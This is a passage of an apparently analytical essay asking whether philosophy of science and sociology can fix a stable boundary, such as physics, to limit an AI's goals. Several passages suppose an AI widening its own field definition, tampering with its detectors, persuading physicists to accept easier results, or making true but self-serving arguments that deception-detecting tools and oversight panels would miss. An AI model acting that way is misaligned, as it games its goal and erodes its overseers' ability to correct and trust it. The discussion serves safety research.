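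His example is Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. The law, if true, applies to monetary exchanges. Each exchange is a physical event, but one may involve strings of wampum, another dollar bills and another a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or".

This is a problem for reduction as many philosophers then understood it. To reduce the law "S1 brings about S2" to physics, they needed a physical category P1 that applies exactly when S1 does, another, P2, that applies exactly when S2 does, and a law of physics that P1 brings about P2. The links between the S and P categories are called bridge laws. A bridge law for money would have to cover every possible monetary system, including those that have never existed. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if a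 single physical category fit even the ones that have existed.

A long list can pick out the right events without being what Fodor calls a natural kind, roughly a category that appears in the laws of some science. Things are often moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about such events. Fodor concluded that there are special sciences because the world contains important regularities that the kinds of physics do not capture, and not just because particles are too small to see.

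Fodor's kinds suggest a rule for an AI that a result belongs to physics only if it can be stated in terms of the natural kinds of physics. The rule works well for excluding economics and politics. An AI could not bring money into its goals by writing a physical description of every possible payment, because such a list is not a physical kind. The rule also works better than a ban on studying certain materials. A ban on studying neurons would not keep an AI out of psychology, since Fodor thinks that machines made of practically anything might have the same psychology as an organism.

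The rule does less well at separating physics from chemistry. Fodor himself counts the physical explanation of the chemical bond among the successes of reduction. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives an even simpler case, the cook's rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate and sourness with hydrogen ions, and can then derive that the mixture will give off bubbles of carbon dioxide. Where science finds such matches, Fodor's argument no longer supplies a boundary. This is tolerable if the purpose is to keep an AI away from people, since it could know a great deal about baking soda without learning anything about them. But the rule does not help with what Boudry called territorial demarcation between neighbouring sciences.

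A more serious difficulty is that Fodor could not say what a natural kind is independently of a science's laws. The natural kinds of a science are the categories in its laws, but people who disagree about the kinds will probably disagree about the laws too, and for the same reasons. "There is no firm footing here," he wrote. This hardly matters for electric charge, which an AI could look up in any textbook. But a research AI will invent new categories, and it would have to know which laws belong to physics before it could tell whether a new category did. This makes the boundary much harder to decide for the AI's own research than for established physics.

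The rule also doesn't cover explanations of single events. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober separates two reductionist claims, that physics can explain every occurrence the special sciences can explain and that it can explain all their laws. Many philosophers think that arguments like Fodor's have refuted both, but Sober disagrees. An AI that wanted physical explanations could want one for how the minister voted last Tuesday, even if no law of physics is about votes. To prevent this, its makers would have to restrict it to general laws, which would also stop it from asking why a particular star exploded.

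Reductionism is now unpopular, and Tahko's *Unity of Science* says that pluralism drives contemporary philosophy of science. But a philosopher can accept that there are many sciences with different categories without being able to say where each one ends.

### Which physics?

Fodor's kinds and the lists that Oppenheim and Putnam proposed both depend on the vocabulary of physics, and that vocabulary changes. In 1980 the philosopher Carl Hempel raised this as an objection to the version of physicalism that says the language of physics can serve for all of science. He asked which physics was meant. Eighteenth-century physics included "caloric fluid", which people then thought was the substance of heat, and today's physics will no doubt change too. Defining the language of physics as one that could express the true theory of all physical phenomena would work only if we already knew what made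 a phenomenon physical.

Philosophers now usually discuss physicalism as a claim about what exists, namely that everything is either physical or depends on something physical. Daniel Stoljar's *Hempel's Dilemma* sets out the argument against it in roughly these steps.

1. If "physical" means whatever current physics describes, physicalism is false.
2. If "physical" means whatever an ideal, finished physics will describe, we do not know what physicalism says.
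3. "Physical" must mean one or the other.
4. So either physicalism is false or we do not know what it says.

The first step is based on the claim that current physics is almost certainly incomplete. Suppose a later theory needs a property F that is not on today's list and is not determined by anything on it. Then F is not physical by today's definition and does not depend on anything physical, so not everything is physical. For the second step, Stoljar imagines that scientists finish physics on 5 November 3027 with a theory about the properties F, G and H. We can label these properties now, but we have no idea what they are.

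In *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, Gyenis (2025) distinguishes a future physics from an ideal one. A future theory might include minds among its basic entities, which is not what physicalists mean by "physical". An ideal theory that by definition accounts for everything would make physicalism true but empty.

The dilemma works a little differently for an AI, because a goal cannot be false. If the AI's makers define physics as what physicists describe now, the boundary stays in place but excludes anything the AI discovers that present theories do not cover. If they define it as what physicists will describe in a century, nobody can decide today whether a given case falls inside the boundary. If they mean a physics that accounts for everything, the boundary excludes nothing.

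Choosing another science would not avoid the problem. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker, in another paper called *Hempel's Dilemma*, argue that if the dilemma applies to physicalism, it applies equally to any theory that describes a deep structure behind experience and is open to change. This includes theories that treat the mind as separate from the body. An AI confined to chemistry or psychology would therefore face the same choice between its field's present theories and its future ones.

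### Answers to the dilemma

Some philosophers, such as Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor, accept the conclusion and think physicalism is not worth debating. Others, such as Geoffrey Hellman and Andrew Melnyk, accept that a physicalism based on current physics is probably false but think it can still matter. An engineer with the second attitude would use today's list and put up with its gaps, as with the stipulated list of 500 quantities.

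Bokulich (2011), in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics*, argues that we can trust current physics within the range of conditions where we understand it well. Physicists may revise their account of what happens inside a black hole, but they will not find that bricks fall upwards. Bokulich thinks that mental processes lie safely within this range, so future physics will make no difference to the relation between mind and body. The argument is a good defence of physicalism, but the range it relies on would be a poor limit for an AI. A research AI confined to that range would be working where the least is left to discover in fundamental physics, and the range would still include the human brain, as Bokulich's argument requires.

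Another approach defines the physical as whatever physics ends up describing, provided that it is not fundamentally mental. Souls would then not count as physical even if a future physics described them. The definition would not exclude the minister, since a physicalist thinks her mind is not fundamental but depends on her neurons, which are physical.

Stoljar rejects the third step. Medieval scholars thought that a thrown stone keeps moving because the thrower gives it "impetus", which gradually runs out. Impetus isn't in current physics, and it won't be in ideal physics (the true, final theory) either, because nothing has it. But it is clearly a physical property, not a mental or magical one. So "physical" can't mean "in current physics" or "in ideal physics". He traces the mistake to the phrase "physical theory", which can refer to a particular theory or to a kind of theory that includes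 medieval and modern examples.

His counterexample seems right, and a boundary based on a kind of theory would not move each time physicists changed their minds. But somebody has to describe that kind of theory. Stoljar suggests treating a physical theory as one that aims to list all the properties and relations needed to explain ordinary physical objects and related phenomena. People can recognise ordinary physical objects well enough to discuss philosophy, but an AI would still have to determine whether a banknote was one, and whether its purchasing power was a related phenomenon.

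Gyenis still treats physicalism as a claim about actual theories, but changes the claim. Each theory sorts regions of space and time into groups, putting two regions in the same group if it gives them the same observable content. A theory that describes rooms as warm or cold makes two groups, and one that gives their temperatures makes many more. If the second theory never puts a warm room and a cold room in the same group, the first theory "supervenes" on the second, in Gyenis's term. He argues that the current special sciences supervene on current physics in this way, and that earlier physics has supervened on later physics often enough for us to expect this to continue. The special sciences would then supervene on future physics too, whatever its account of particles turns out to be.

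If Gyenis is right, the observable differences that physics can register stay stable as its theories change. But this result concerns what physics will continue to cover, while a limit on an AI depends on what physics leaves out. On his view, physics can register any observable difference that economics can, so his stable physics has no boundary that excludes economics.

Dahan, in *There IS a Question of Physicalism*, argues that the dilemma arises because the boundaries of the concept "physical" are hard to set, and that physicalists must make sure physics does not expand artificially. Physicists have little motive to reclassify things such as votes as physical just to make physicalism true, but an AI whose goals are limited to physics might have a motive to do so, because a broader definition would permit it more goals. A firm boundary is therefore harder to maintain for the AI than for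 the philosophers.

### Domains united by a problem

Shifting boundaries would be less worrying if they shifted only for good reasons, and Dudley Shapere, a philosopher who studied how sciences develop, thought that they do. Shapere (1974), in *Discovery, Rationality, and Progress in Science*, observes that scientists at any given stage treat a certain body of information as something to investigate, and give it a name such as "electricity" or "light". He calls such a body a domain. Abímbólá (2006), in *Rationality and Methodological Change*, gives three marks of a domain in Shapere's sense: it contains items of information, including facts, laws and accepted theories; some deep unity connects the items; and together they raise problems that scientists try to solve.

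On this account, the facts that make up a science must together raise a problem that needs a theory to solve. The minister's weight and the charge of an electron are both facts about matter, but together they raise no such problem. An AI could test a new question by asking whether the answer would help explain the items already in its domain. This would exclude most facts about ministers, and it is a better test than asking whether the question is about matter.

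Domains change as scientists learn more. People once grouped substances by how they looked, what they were for or where they came from, and later found that many of these similarities were superficial. In the seventeenth century natural philosophy included much that is now separate, and Kepler studied the musical harmonies of the planets' motions as well as their orbits. In the nineteenth century, Shapere says, scientists gained more reasons to think that electricity, magnetism, chemistry and light were related and to look for a common account of them. In 1820, for example, Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current deflects a compass needle. This discovery would have given an AI confined to electricity a strong reason to study compasses, when it had none before.

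It would also have had a reason to care about animals. In the 1780s Luigi Galvani made the legs of dead frogs twitch with electricity, and in the nineteenth century physiologists showed that nerves carry electrical signals. By Shapere's standards these were good reasons to study nerves as part of the domain of electricity, and the next step would have been to study brains. Evidence that two subjects belong together does not show whether an AI can safely study both.

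Shapere's standards for what counts as a good reason can also change, because he holds that the methods and aims of science change along with its beliefs. Abímbólá notes that this threatens to leave no independent way of judging between two sets of standards. Shapere rejects that conclusion and maintains, in *Reasons, radical change and incommensurability in science* (2001), that even radical changes happen for reasons. He may well be right about human scientists, whose colleagues can dispute their reasons. But an AI that both found the evidence for enlarging its domain and judged whether it was good enough would be deciding its own limits.

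Philosophers who agree about the history can still disagree about how many domains there were. Darden and Maull (1977), in *Interfield Theories*, discuss genetics, which studied heredity by breeding organisms, and cytology, which studied cells through microscopes. Geneticists could not find out where genes were with their own techniques. They learned that genes are in the chromosomes from a theory that connected the two fields. Darden and Maull say that the fields remained separate but related, though they think Shapere would probably have said that the two had become one domain. For a historian this is mostly a choice of words, but an AI confined to genetics would be free to care about cells for their own sake only if the two fields were one domain. The boundary would therefore fail the requirement that competent judges agree. Darden and Maull also doubt that anyone will easily find criteria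 for fields that apply to every period.

### When a goal outlives its theory

Even if nobody changes the definition of an AI's field, the AI may change how it describes the world. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is defined in terms of its ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. If the agent adopts a better ontology, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning, which he calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that has learned only classical physics might want to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it learns quantum physics, it finds that atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. It then has to work out what its goal means before it can plan how to achieve it.

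De Blanc works through a much smaller case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc translates each new square into the old map and gives it the value the old goal gave there. If the translation is uncertain, the square gets an average of the old values weighted by probability. To find the translation, a program searches for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that make the two maps match as closely as possible in what the agent will see and where each move will take it. The program starts from random mappings and improves them step by step. It found several different solutions that small changes could not improve, and de Blanc reports the best result from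 ten runs.

In that result the two squares at each end of the new corridor match single squares in the old one. The middle square matches the old second square with a probability of 0.503 and the old third square with a probability of 0.496. This makes no difference to de Blanc's agent, which goes to the right end as most people would expect. But suppose that its goal had been to stay in the left half of the corridor, which is a limit with a boundary. The same translation gives these values:

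| Square in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching square in the old corridor | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal is the left half | 1 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

The old boundary ran between the second and third squares, and it now passes through the new middle square. Neither map shows which side that square belongs on, because the corridor is symmetric. Giving the square a value of about a half represents the uncertainty but does not settle whether the agent may stand there.

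Even the original goal has more than one reasonable translation. In the old corridor, the right end was also the square three steps from the left end, so the programmer never had to say which description she meant. In the new corridor these are different squares, and de Blanc admits that the agent might, at a stretch, go to the fourth square instead of the fifth.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. *Embedded Agency* still listed ontological crises as an open problem eight years later. One way to avoid them is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same when the theory changes. But the programmer cares about the world, and the readings are only a stand-in for it. An AI whose goal was a certain signal from its detectors might find it easier to tamper with the detectors than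 to do the physics.

Hempel's example, caloric, comes from the history of physics. Supporters of the theory thought caloric was a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones and cannot be created or destroyed. By the 1850s physicists had replaced the theory with thermodynamics, which treats heat as a way of transferring energy. If engineers in 1800 had built an AI whose final goal was to know how much caloric each body contains and where it goes, the AI would then have had to decide what its goal referred to.

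When a hot lump of copper cools in a bucket of water, the water gains whatever the copper loses, so "caloric" translates naturally here as energy. But in 1824 Sadi Carnot also used caloric to explain steam engines. He thought caloric passes through an engine undiminished and drives the engine by dropping from a high temperature to a low one, as falling water drives a mill.

According to thermodynamics, an ideal engine that takes 400 joules of heat from a boiler at 400 kelvin and releases heat at 300 kelvin turns 100 joules into work and releases the other 300. Less heat therefore leaves the engine than enters it. Entropy, which in this case is the heat divided by the temperature at which it flows, passes through undiminished, because the engine takes in 400/400 = 1 joule per kelvin and releases 300/300 = 1 joule per kelvin. "Caloric" therefore translates best here as "entropy". That translation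 is wrong for the bucket, because the total entropy rises as the copper cools.

If an AI's final goal referred to caloric, the AI could reinterpret it as a goal about energy or about entropy. Both interpretations would be equally faithful to the original goal, but they would lead the AI to investigate different things. The AI might also conclude that caloric doesn't exist and that it no longer wants anything. The old theory doesn't determine which interpretation is right, because it had only one quantity where the new theory has two. Physicists never had to choose, because they could drop the concept of caloric and study both energy and entropy. An agent whose final goal contained the concept would have to decide how much to value each.

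## How scientists draw and redraw the boundaries of their work

Universities teach chemistry and not alchemy, funding agencies support physicists and not psychics, and journal editors reject some manuscripts as unscientific, although nobody has settled how to define science or physics. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) examines how people make these distinctions. It treats the boundary of science as a practical problem for scientists, who can gain or lose money, jobs and authority depending on where it is drawn. Gieryn uses the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science and so present some other activity as non-science.

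### Tyndall's two descriptions of science

The physicist John Tyndall succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and lectured to the public there. Victorian Britain had few paid posts for scientists, and Tyndall's friend Thomas Huxley complained that no amount of skill in biology was sure to be "convertible into bread and cheese". Tyndall wanted public money for research and a larger place for science in education. But the clergy had great influence over schools and universities, and engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs with little apparent help from scientists.

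When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited a national day of prayer. Tyndall encouraged an experiment to compare the death rates at one hospital before and after the whole country prayed for its patients. Nobody carried it out. In lectures from this period, he described science as useful and empirical. He said that scientists check their theories against observable facts, that theologians resent any attempt to check theirs, and that religion's contribution is emotional comfort.

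He described science very differently when he compared it with engineering. He said brewers had learned from long experience how to make good beer but couldn't explain why a batch went sour. Scientists, in his account, look for the unseen causes behind the facts and want knowledge for its own sake, while the "practical mechanician" wants to make money. He thought science, like Homer's *Iliad*, didn't need practical uses.

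According to Gieryn, Tyndall presented science as useful in some lectures and as above mere usefulness in others because he needed different things from each audience. If he had defended science only as useful, the government could have answered, as Prime Minister Gladstone often did, that industrialists should pay for it out of their profits. Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the country's elite, were also more likely to make room for science as a source of intellectual discipline than as a way of getting rich.

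An engineer who built an AI to care only about "science" would have included the telegraph if she defined the word from Tyndall's lectures on religion, but not if she used his lectures on engineering. Competent judges are supposed to agree about a boundary that limits an AI, but Tyndall was a competent judge and drew this one in two different places.

### How Edinburgh's anatomists shut out phrenology

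Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that a large organ makes a bump on the skull. Their most vocal supporter in Edinburgh, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist until at least 1820, but the anatomists at the city's medical school wanted to exclude him from science.

Combe claimed that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton tested this and found the opposite. Combe replied that Hamilton's measurements didn't matter because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Combe also told his audiences to observe nature and judge for themselves, while his opponents said that only people with the right training could evaluate claims about the brain.

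Hamilton had the stronger argument about the evidence, and scientists no longer judge people's character from their skulls. But the anatomists also had their own field to protect. By custom they studied the structure of the body and moral philosophers studied the mind, while phrenologists claimed to have the only complete science of both. Phrenologists also held that a person's religiousness depended on the size of their organ of "veneration", which might have turned the Church against other scientists too.

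Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let him form a section for phrenology. Other scientists later brought some phrenological ideas into physiological psychology without admitting the phrenologists. The boundary therefore worked partly by excluding people, so a list of permitted ideas based on it would have been misleading. An AI that followed the anatomists' practice would have learned to ignore the idea that different parts of the brain do different things, and then to accept it once more respected scientists had adopted it.

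### Secrecy and money in 1982

In August 1982 the US Department of Defense stopped scientists from presenting about 150 of the 626 papers planned for an optical engineering conference in San Diego. The papers were not secret, but some concerned optical technologies used in laser communication, and scientists from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe were attending. The following month a panel of the National Academy of Sciences published a report on whether open scientific communication was helping the Soviet military.

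The panel separated basic research in universities from its technological applications. It argued that university scientists produce knowledge for its own sake, not the "recipes" a factory needs to build hardware. It said the government should leave university research unrestricted, because the Soviet Union was getting American technology mainly through equipment purchases, spying and illegal trade. But the panel also argued that America's technological leadership depended heavily on this research, and noted that federal funding for universities had levelled off about 15 years earlier. It even said that the distinction between basic and applied research was "becoming less relevant" at the cutting edge of many fields.

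Gieryn accepts that these claims can all be true, because basic knowledge can lead to weapons and products over time. He is interested in how the panel drew a clear line when discussing secrecy but blurred it when discussing money. An AI's makers would need the same line to keep reactors and bombs out of its interests.

### Redrawing a boundary without lying

Gieryn concludes from these cases that a profession is likely to do boundary-work in three situations. Its members may want to expand into territory that others claim, as Tyndall did. They may want a monopoly, as the anatomists did when they labelled a rival a pseudo-scientist. Or they may want autonomy, as the National Academy's panel did, and then it helps to blame people outside the profession for harmful uses of science.

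He doesn't think any of these scientists acted in bad faith. Science really is both empirical and theoretical, and both pure and applied, so scientists can choose among several true descriptions of it. Their interests influence which one they choose for a given audience.

Gieryn's article contains no detailed case of a boundary between neighbouring sciences, such as physics and chemistry. He says that boundary-work is "no doubt useful" there too, and quotes a historian of biochemistry who calls disciplines "political institutions". That is plausible, since departments compete for posts and money much as professions do. His later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (Gieryn, 1998), adds episodes such as cold fusion and organic farming, and he finds no stable criteria that absolutely distinguish science from non-science. Laudan had already reached a similar view by studying the history of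 philosophy.

A boundary can be usable even if the people who drew it stood to gain from it. Armies and diplomats fixed most borders between countries for their own advantage, yet a surveyor can still say which country a farm is in. The anatomists had selfish reasons to exclude phrenology, but they were right that bumps on the skull don't reveal character. Gieryn also chose his cases because they were disputes. Sociologists have little to write about when a boundary causes no controversy, as when a journal editor rejects a paper on alchemy.

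### A legal boundary around "fundamental research"

American law provides a better test of whether such a boundary can work, because officials and universities have applied it for decades. US export controls require a licence to share certain technical information with foreigners, and letting a foreign student see it in an American laboratory can count as an export. Information from "fundamental research" is generally exempt.

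President Reagan's directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), or NSDD-189, defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It contrasts this with proprietary research and with industrial development, design and production, whose results people ordinarily restrict for commercial or security reasons.

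The directive cites the National Academy's 1982 study but draws the boundary differently. The panel had defended basic research, while the directive also includes applied research. The new test depends on what happens to the results and hardly at all on the content of the work. A physicist who measures how an alloy absorbs neutrons is doing fundamental research if she is free to publish, but not if she makes the same measurement for a company that keeps it secret.

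Checking whether the sponsor has a right to stop publication is much easier than judging whether her work is pure. A university's lawyers can find the answer in the contract without understanding any neutron physics.

The directive also makes federal agencies responsible for deciding the hard cases. Before awarding a grant or contract, an agency must determine whether the work should be classified, and it must review its awards periodically afterwards. If the agency does not classify the research, nobody may restrict how scientists conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Courts can also decide where the boundary lies, regardless of the scientist's own opinion. In 2008 a jury in Tennessee convicted John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist, of illegally exporting technical data from an Air Force drone project, partly by letting graduate students from China and Iran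 work with it. His university's export control officer had warned him that the data were restricted.

The directive's 1985 definition of fundamental research is still in use. COGR, an association of research universities, noted in 2001 that no president had revoked the directive. In a later memorandum, which AAU published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, the Defense Department told its contracting officials to respect it. Stony Brook University's *How is Fundamental Research Defined?* still gives researchers the 1985 definition. Since 2016, the Commerce Department's export rules have used a similar definition that adds mathematics and requires that the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publishing.

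The definition's wording has been more stable than the protection it provides. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in *Physics Today*, welcomed the directive in 1985 as a policy that scientists had "fought hard for". But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported a loophole that the administration was already using to reassert control. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon told 30 universities they could lose federal money unless they examined their links with institutions abroad, and that some cut those links. Officials can restrict research in this way without changing the definition.

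The exemption shows that a boundary made by interested parties can be decidable and can keep its wording for 40 years, but it would be a poor limit on an AI's goals. An AI that cared only about fundamental research could bring almost any result inside the boundary by publishing it, and publication can be the dangerous step. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris not to publish its measurements of the neutrons released when a uranium nucleus splits, because they bore on whether a bomb was possible. Joliot published them, so they would count as fundamental research under the later American definition. Under the directive, officials address danger separately, by deciding whether to classify the research.

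### What mathematicians are trying to do

An AI whose goal is to "do mathematics" needs to know what mathematicians aim to achieve as well as which topics are mathematical. In 2026 mathematicians publicly disagreed about those aims. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a statement that Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

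The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they complain that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal, "conceptual understanding and insight". On this view, understanding is the final goal of mathematics and solving problems is an instrumental one. They say mathematicians seldom had to choose between the two because the solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. People who wanted solutions therefore did much the same work as people who wanted insight. Now that an AI can produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, the two goals require different behaviour.

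Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the statement but declined to sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who work on problems in order to understand. He doesn't think either temperament is wrong. He also recalls an attempt of his own that solved nothing but added to his understanding. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers of whole numbers, and he understood the topic better when he met it later at school.

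An AI that wanted to settle open questions would choose different work from one that wanted understanding. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson published a proof about finite groups that fills more than 250 pages. The first AI would have no reason to look at it again, because the question is settled, but the second might spend months looking for a proof that a student could follow.

The students who organised the Caltech "Mathathon" changed the event's goal within weeks. They had planned for 100 teams to attack open problems with AI, but an open letter against the event attracted about 2,000 signatures. After talking with some of the signatories, they decided to look for new proofs of old results instead, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. They began collecting proofs that are long and hard to understand, including one as long as Feit and Thompson's. The profession was divided,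 since about 2,000 people had applied to take part or to judge. An AI that took its goal from mathematicians' practice in August would have had a different goal from one that did so in October.

Understanding is also harder to define than solving. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed repeatedly. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand. In the other response, the mathematician Levent Doğan accepts that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities have always rewarded producing papers. If he is right, an AI would infer from hiring decisions that the goal of mathematics is to produce papers, but from the medallists' statement that it is to gain understanding. In *Mathematics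 of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want to bring hiring closer to the goal of understanding by giving more weight to talks, discussion and oral examinations.

Harris (2026) writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. Because that understanding is human, an AI with this final goal would care, for the sake of mathematics, what people study, how long they concentrate and whether they would rather be doing something else. It would also have a direct interest in schools. Solving problems is a cruder goal, and an AI that pursued it might still want every computer it could get, but the goal itself does not refer to people. Many mathematicians find the first account more faithful to their subject, but it is worse at keeping an AI's goals away from human beings.

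Gieryn's analysis fits this dispute fairly well. Harris helped write the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, and he presents it as a defence of the discipline's autonomy. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, admits in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he and his colleagues fear for their jobs. He thinks many recent statements confuse this fear with the question of what mathematics is for. In his view, mathematics should enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether humans or AIs make the discoveries. None of this shows that the medallists are wrong or insincere. They had always valued insight, but they had less reason to define mathematics by it when only people could solve the problems.

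### Who counts as the author

Mathematicians also disagree about whether an AI that proves a theorem is doing mathematics or is a tool that someone else is using. In May, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) discussed a result that OpenAI had obtained with an unreleased model. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the result in his own paper. If the two papers were merged, the blogger could think of no better author list than Sawin and OpenAI. But in the blogger's view, once OpenAI released the model, anyone who used it to solve another problem would need to disclose its use but not list OpenAI as an author, because the model would then be a tool.

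Under this rule, the same program could produce the same proof on two different days and have a different standing each time, depending on who else was allowed to use it. The rule is a reasonable way to share credit, which is the purpose of authorship. But it does not describe what the program did, so an AI that wanted to "do mathematics" could not use the rule to tell whether it had done any.

### Taking a boundary from practice

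If engineers told an AI to count as physics whatever physicists treat as physics, it would get many clear cases right, but it would also have a motive to change what they treat as physics. For example, if its final goal were to produce results that physicists accept as physics, it could do difficult experiments or persuade physicists to accept easier results. Persuading them might take less work. A fixed definition gives the AI no such motive, though it goes out of date as the science develops.

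The AI could also use arguments that scientists have made in public since Tyndall's time. To get a larger accelerator, it could point out that physicists have long asked governments for money and that their experiments depend on engineering. If its overseers worried about a dangerous result, it could answer that it only produces knowledge and that other people decide how to use it. Transparency tools that look for deception might find none, because both statements are true and boundary-work doesn't require bad faith. If a human critic objected, the AI could say that only experts can judge such matters, as the anatomists said of phrenology.

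Scientists have not always got their way, because people with different interests also had a say. Tyndall advised the Board of Trade on how to light Britain's lighthouses, and argued that this needed more fundamental research. The board preferred its engineers' advice, and in 1882 he resigned in protest. Federal agencies likewise decide whether to classify research before they pay for it. An AI that applies a goal limit to itself has no opponent of this kind. Its makers could supply one by adding an action limit that requires a panel of people to approve each project before it starts.

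Such a panel would make the boundary firmer as long as its members could understand the proposals. If the AI were by far the best physicist available, the members would need it to explain the same proposals it was asking them to approve. They could at least compare each proposal with decisions made without an AI's influence, since physics journals accepted and rejected papers for more than a century before any AI had something to gain from the result.

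## What publication records show about the edges of physics

The papers physicists publish and cite are a record of what they treat as physics. In *A century of physics*, Sinatra, Deville and colleagues (2015) used this record to look for the field's boundary. They thought the usual definition, the science of matter and energy, was increasingly inaccurate, and preferred the Cambridge physicist Sam Edwards's remark that "physics is what physicists do."

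### Finding physics outside physics journals

The simplest rule is to count a paper as physics if it appeared in a physics journal. Sinatra and colleagues identified 242 physics journals in Web of Science, a large index of scientific papers. Those journals published about 2.4 million "core" physics papers between 1900 and 2012. An AI could apply this rule by looking up the journal, but it would misclassify some famous papers. Edward Lorenz published the founding paper of chaos theory in the *Journal of the Atmospheric Sciences*, and many influential physics papers appear in *Nature* or *Science*, which cover every field.

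To find the missing papers, the researchers compared each paper's links to the core with the number expected by chance. Suppose a paper has 30 references, and 10% of all citations to earlier papers go to core physics. If its references were picked at random, about 3 would be to core physics. If 21 of the 30 are, the ratio is 21/3 = 7. The researchers calculated a similar ratio for the later papers that cite it.

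Several of the same researchers describe the method more fully in a later study, *Taking Census of Physics* (Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues, 2019). They set the cutoff for each ratio at the level that 90% of the papers in physics journals exceed, so a ratio slightly above 1 was not enough. They added the papers that qualified to the core and ran the comparison again, because any paper that cited a new member now had one more link to physics. They repeated this until no more papers qualified, which took about ten rounds.

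Outside the physics journals, Sinatra and colleagues found 4.5 million papers that cited physics papers unusually often and 3.8 million that physics papers cited unusually often. The 3.2 million papers in both groups had the same pattern of references and citations as papers in physics journals, so the researchers counted them as physics too. This brought the total to 5.6 million physics papers, 57% of them published outside physics journals.

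The researchers tested the method on papers from *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which label some of their papers as physics. It recognised 1,088 of 1,178 physics papers and wrongly admitted 17 of 3,715 others. The method may do slightly worse elsewhere, because the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on papers from these two journals. The 3,715 other papers were also known to have no relation to physics, so they were easier to reject than borderline papers would be.

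We can tell which side of this boundary a finished paper falls on once other people have had time to cite it. But an AI choosing its next project could use only the references it expected to make, since nobody has cited work that doesn't exist yet. On the 2015 figures, that weaker test would admit all 4.5 million papers that draw on physics, including 1.3 million that physicists did not cite unusually often in return.

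### Why it matters that the expansion stopped

The enlarged field has made up about 22% of the scientific literature since the 1980s, with 10% in physics journals and 12% elsewhere. If fields blended smoothly into one another, each new paper might have brought in its neighbours until the field included most of science. This method would have found no distinct group of papers if scientists cited one another without regard to field. Physics therefore has a boundary that appears in citation patterns and that no committee set.

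Exactly where the expansion stopped depends partly on the method. As the core grows, chance alone would produce more links to it, but the cutoff stays the same. If half of all citations went to physics, a paper that cited only physics would have a ratio of just 2. A lower cutoff would have counted more papers as physics. The result is good evidence that physicists cite one another much more than they cite outsiders, but weaker evidence for any particular boundary.

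More than half of physics papers also appeared outside physics journals, the field's most obvious boundary. This was already true in 1945, when physics journals published about 4% of the scientific literature and physics papers in other journals made up about 6%. Counting a few more journals as physics journals would not solve the problem. In the 2019 study, the ten outside journals with the most physics papers had published about 312,000 of them, only 7% of the physics papers found outside physics journals. The ten include *Surface Science* and the *Review of Scientific Instruments*, which many physicists would probably call physics journals. They also include *Nature*, the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Macromolecules*.

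An engineer who limited an AI to the contents of physics journals would therefore exclude much of physics, but allowing all similar work as well would make the field more than twice as large.

### Has physics become more open?

Core physics papers cited other core papers 11.1 times as often as expected by chance between 1950 and 1960, and 7.0 times as often between 1990 and 2000. Sinatra and colleagues conclude that core physics has lost some of its "tribal nature" and become more open to other literature.

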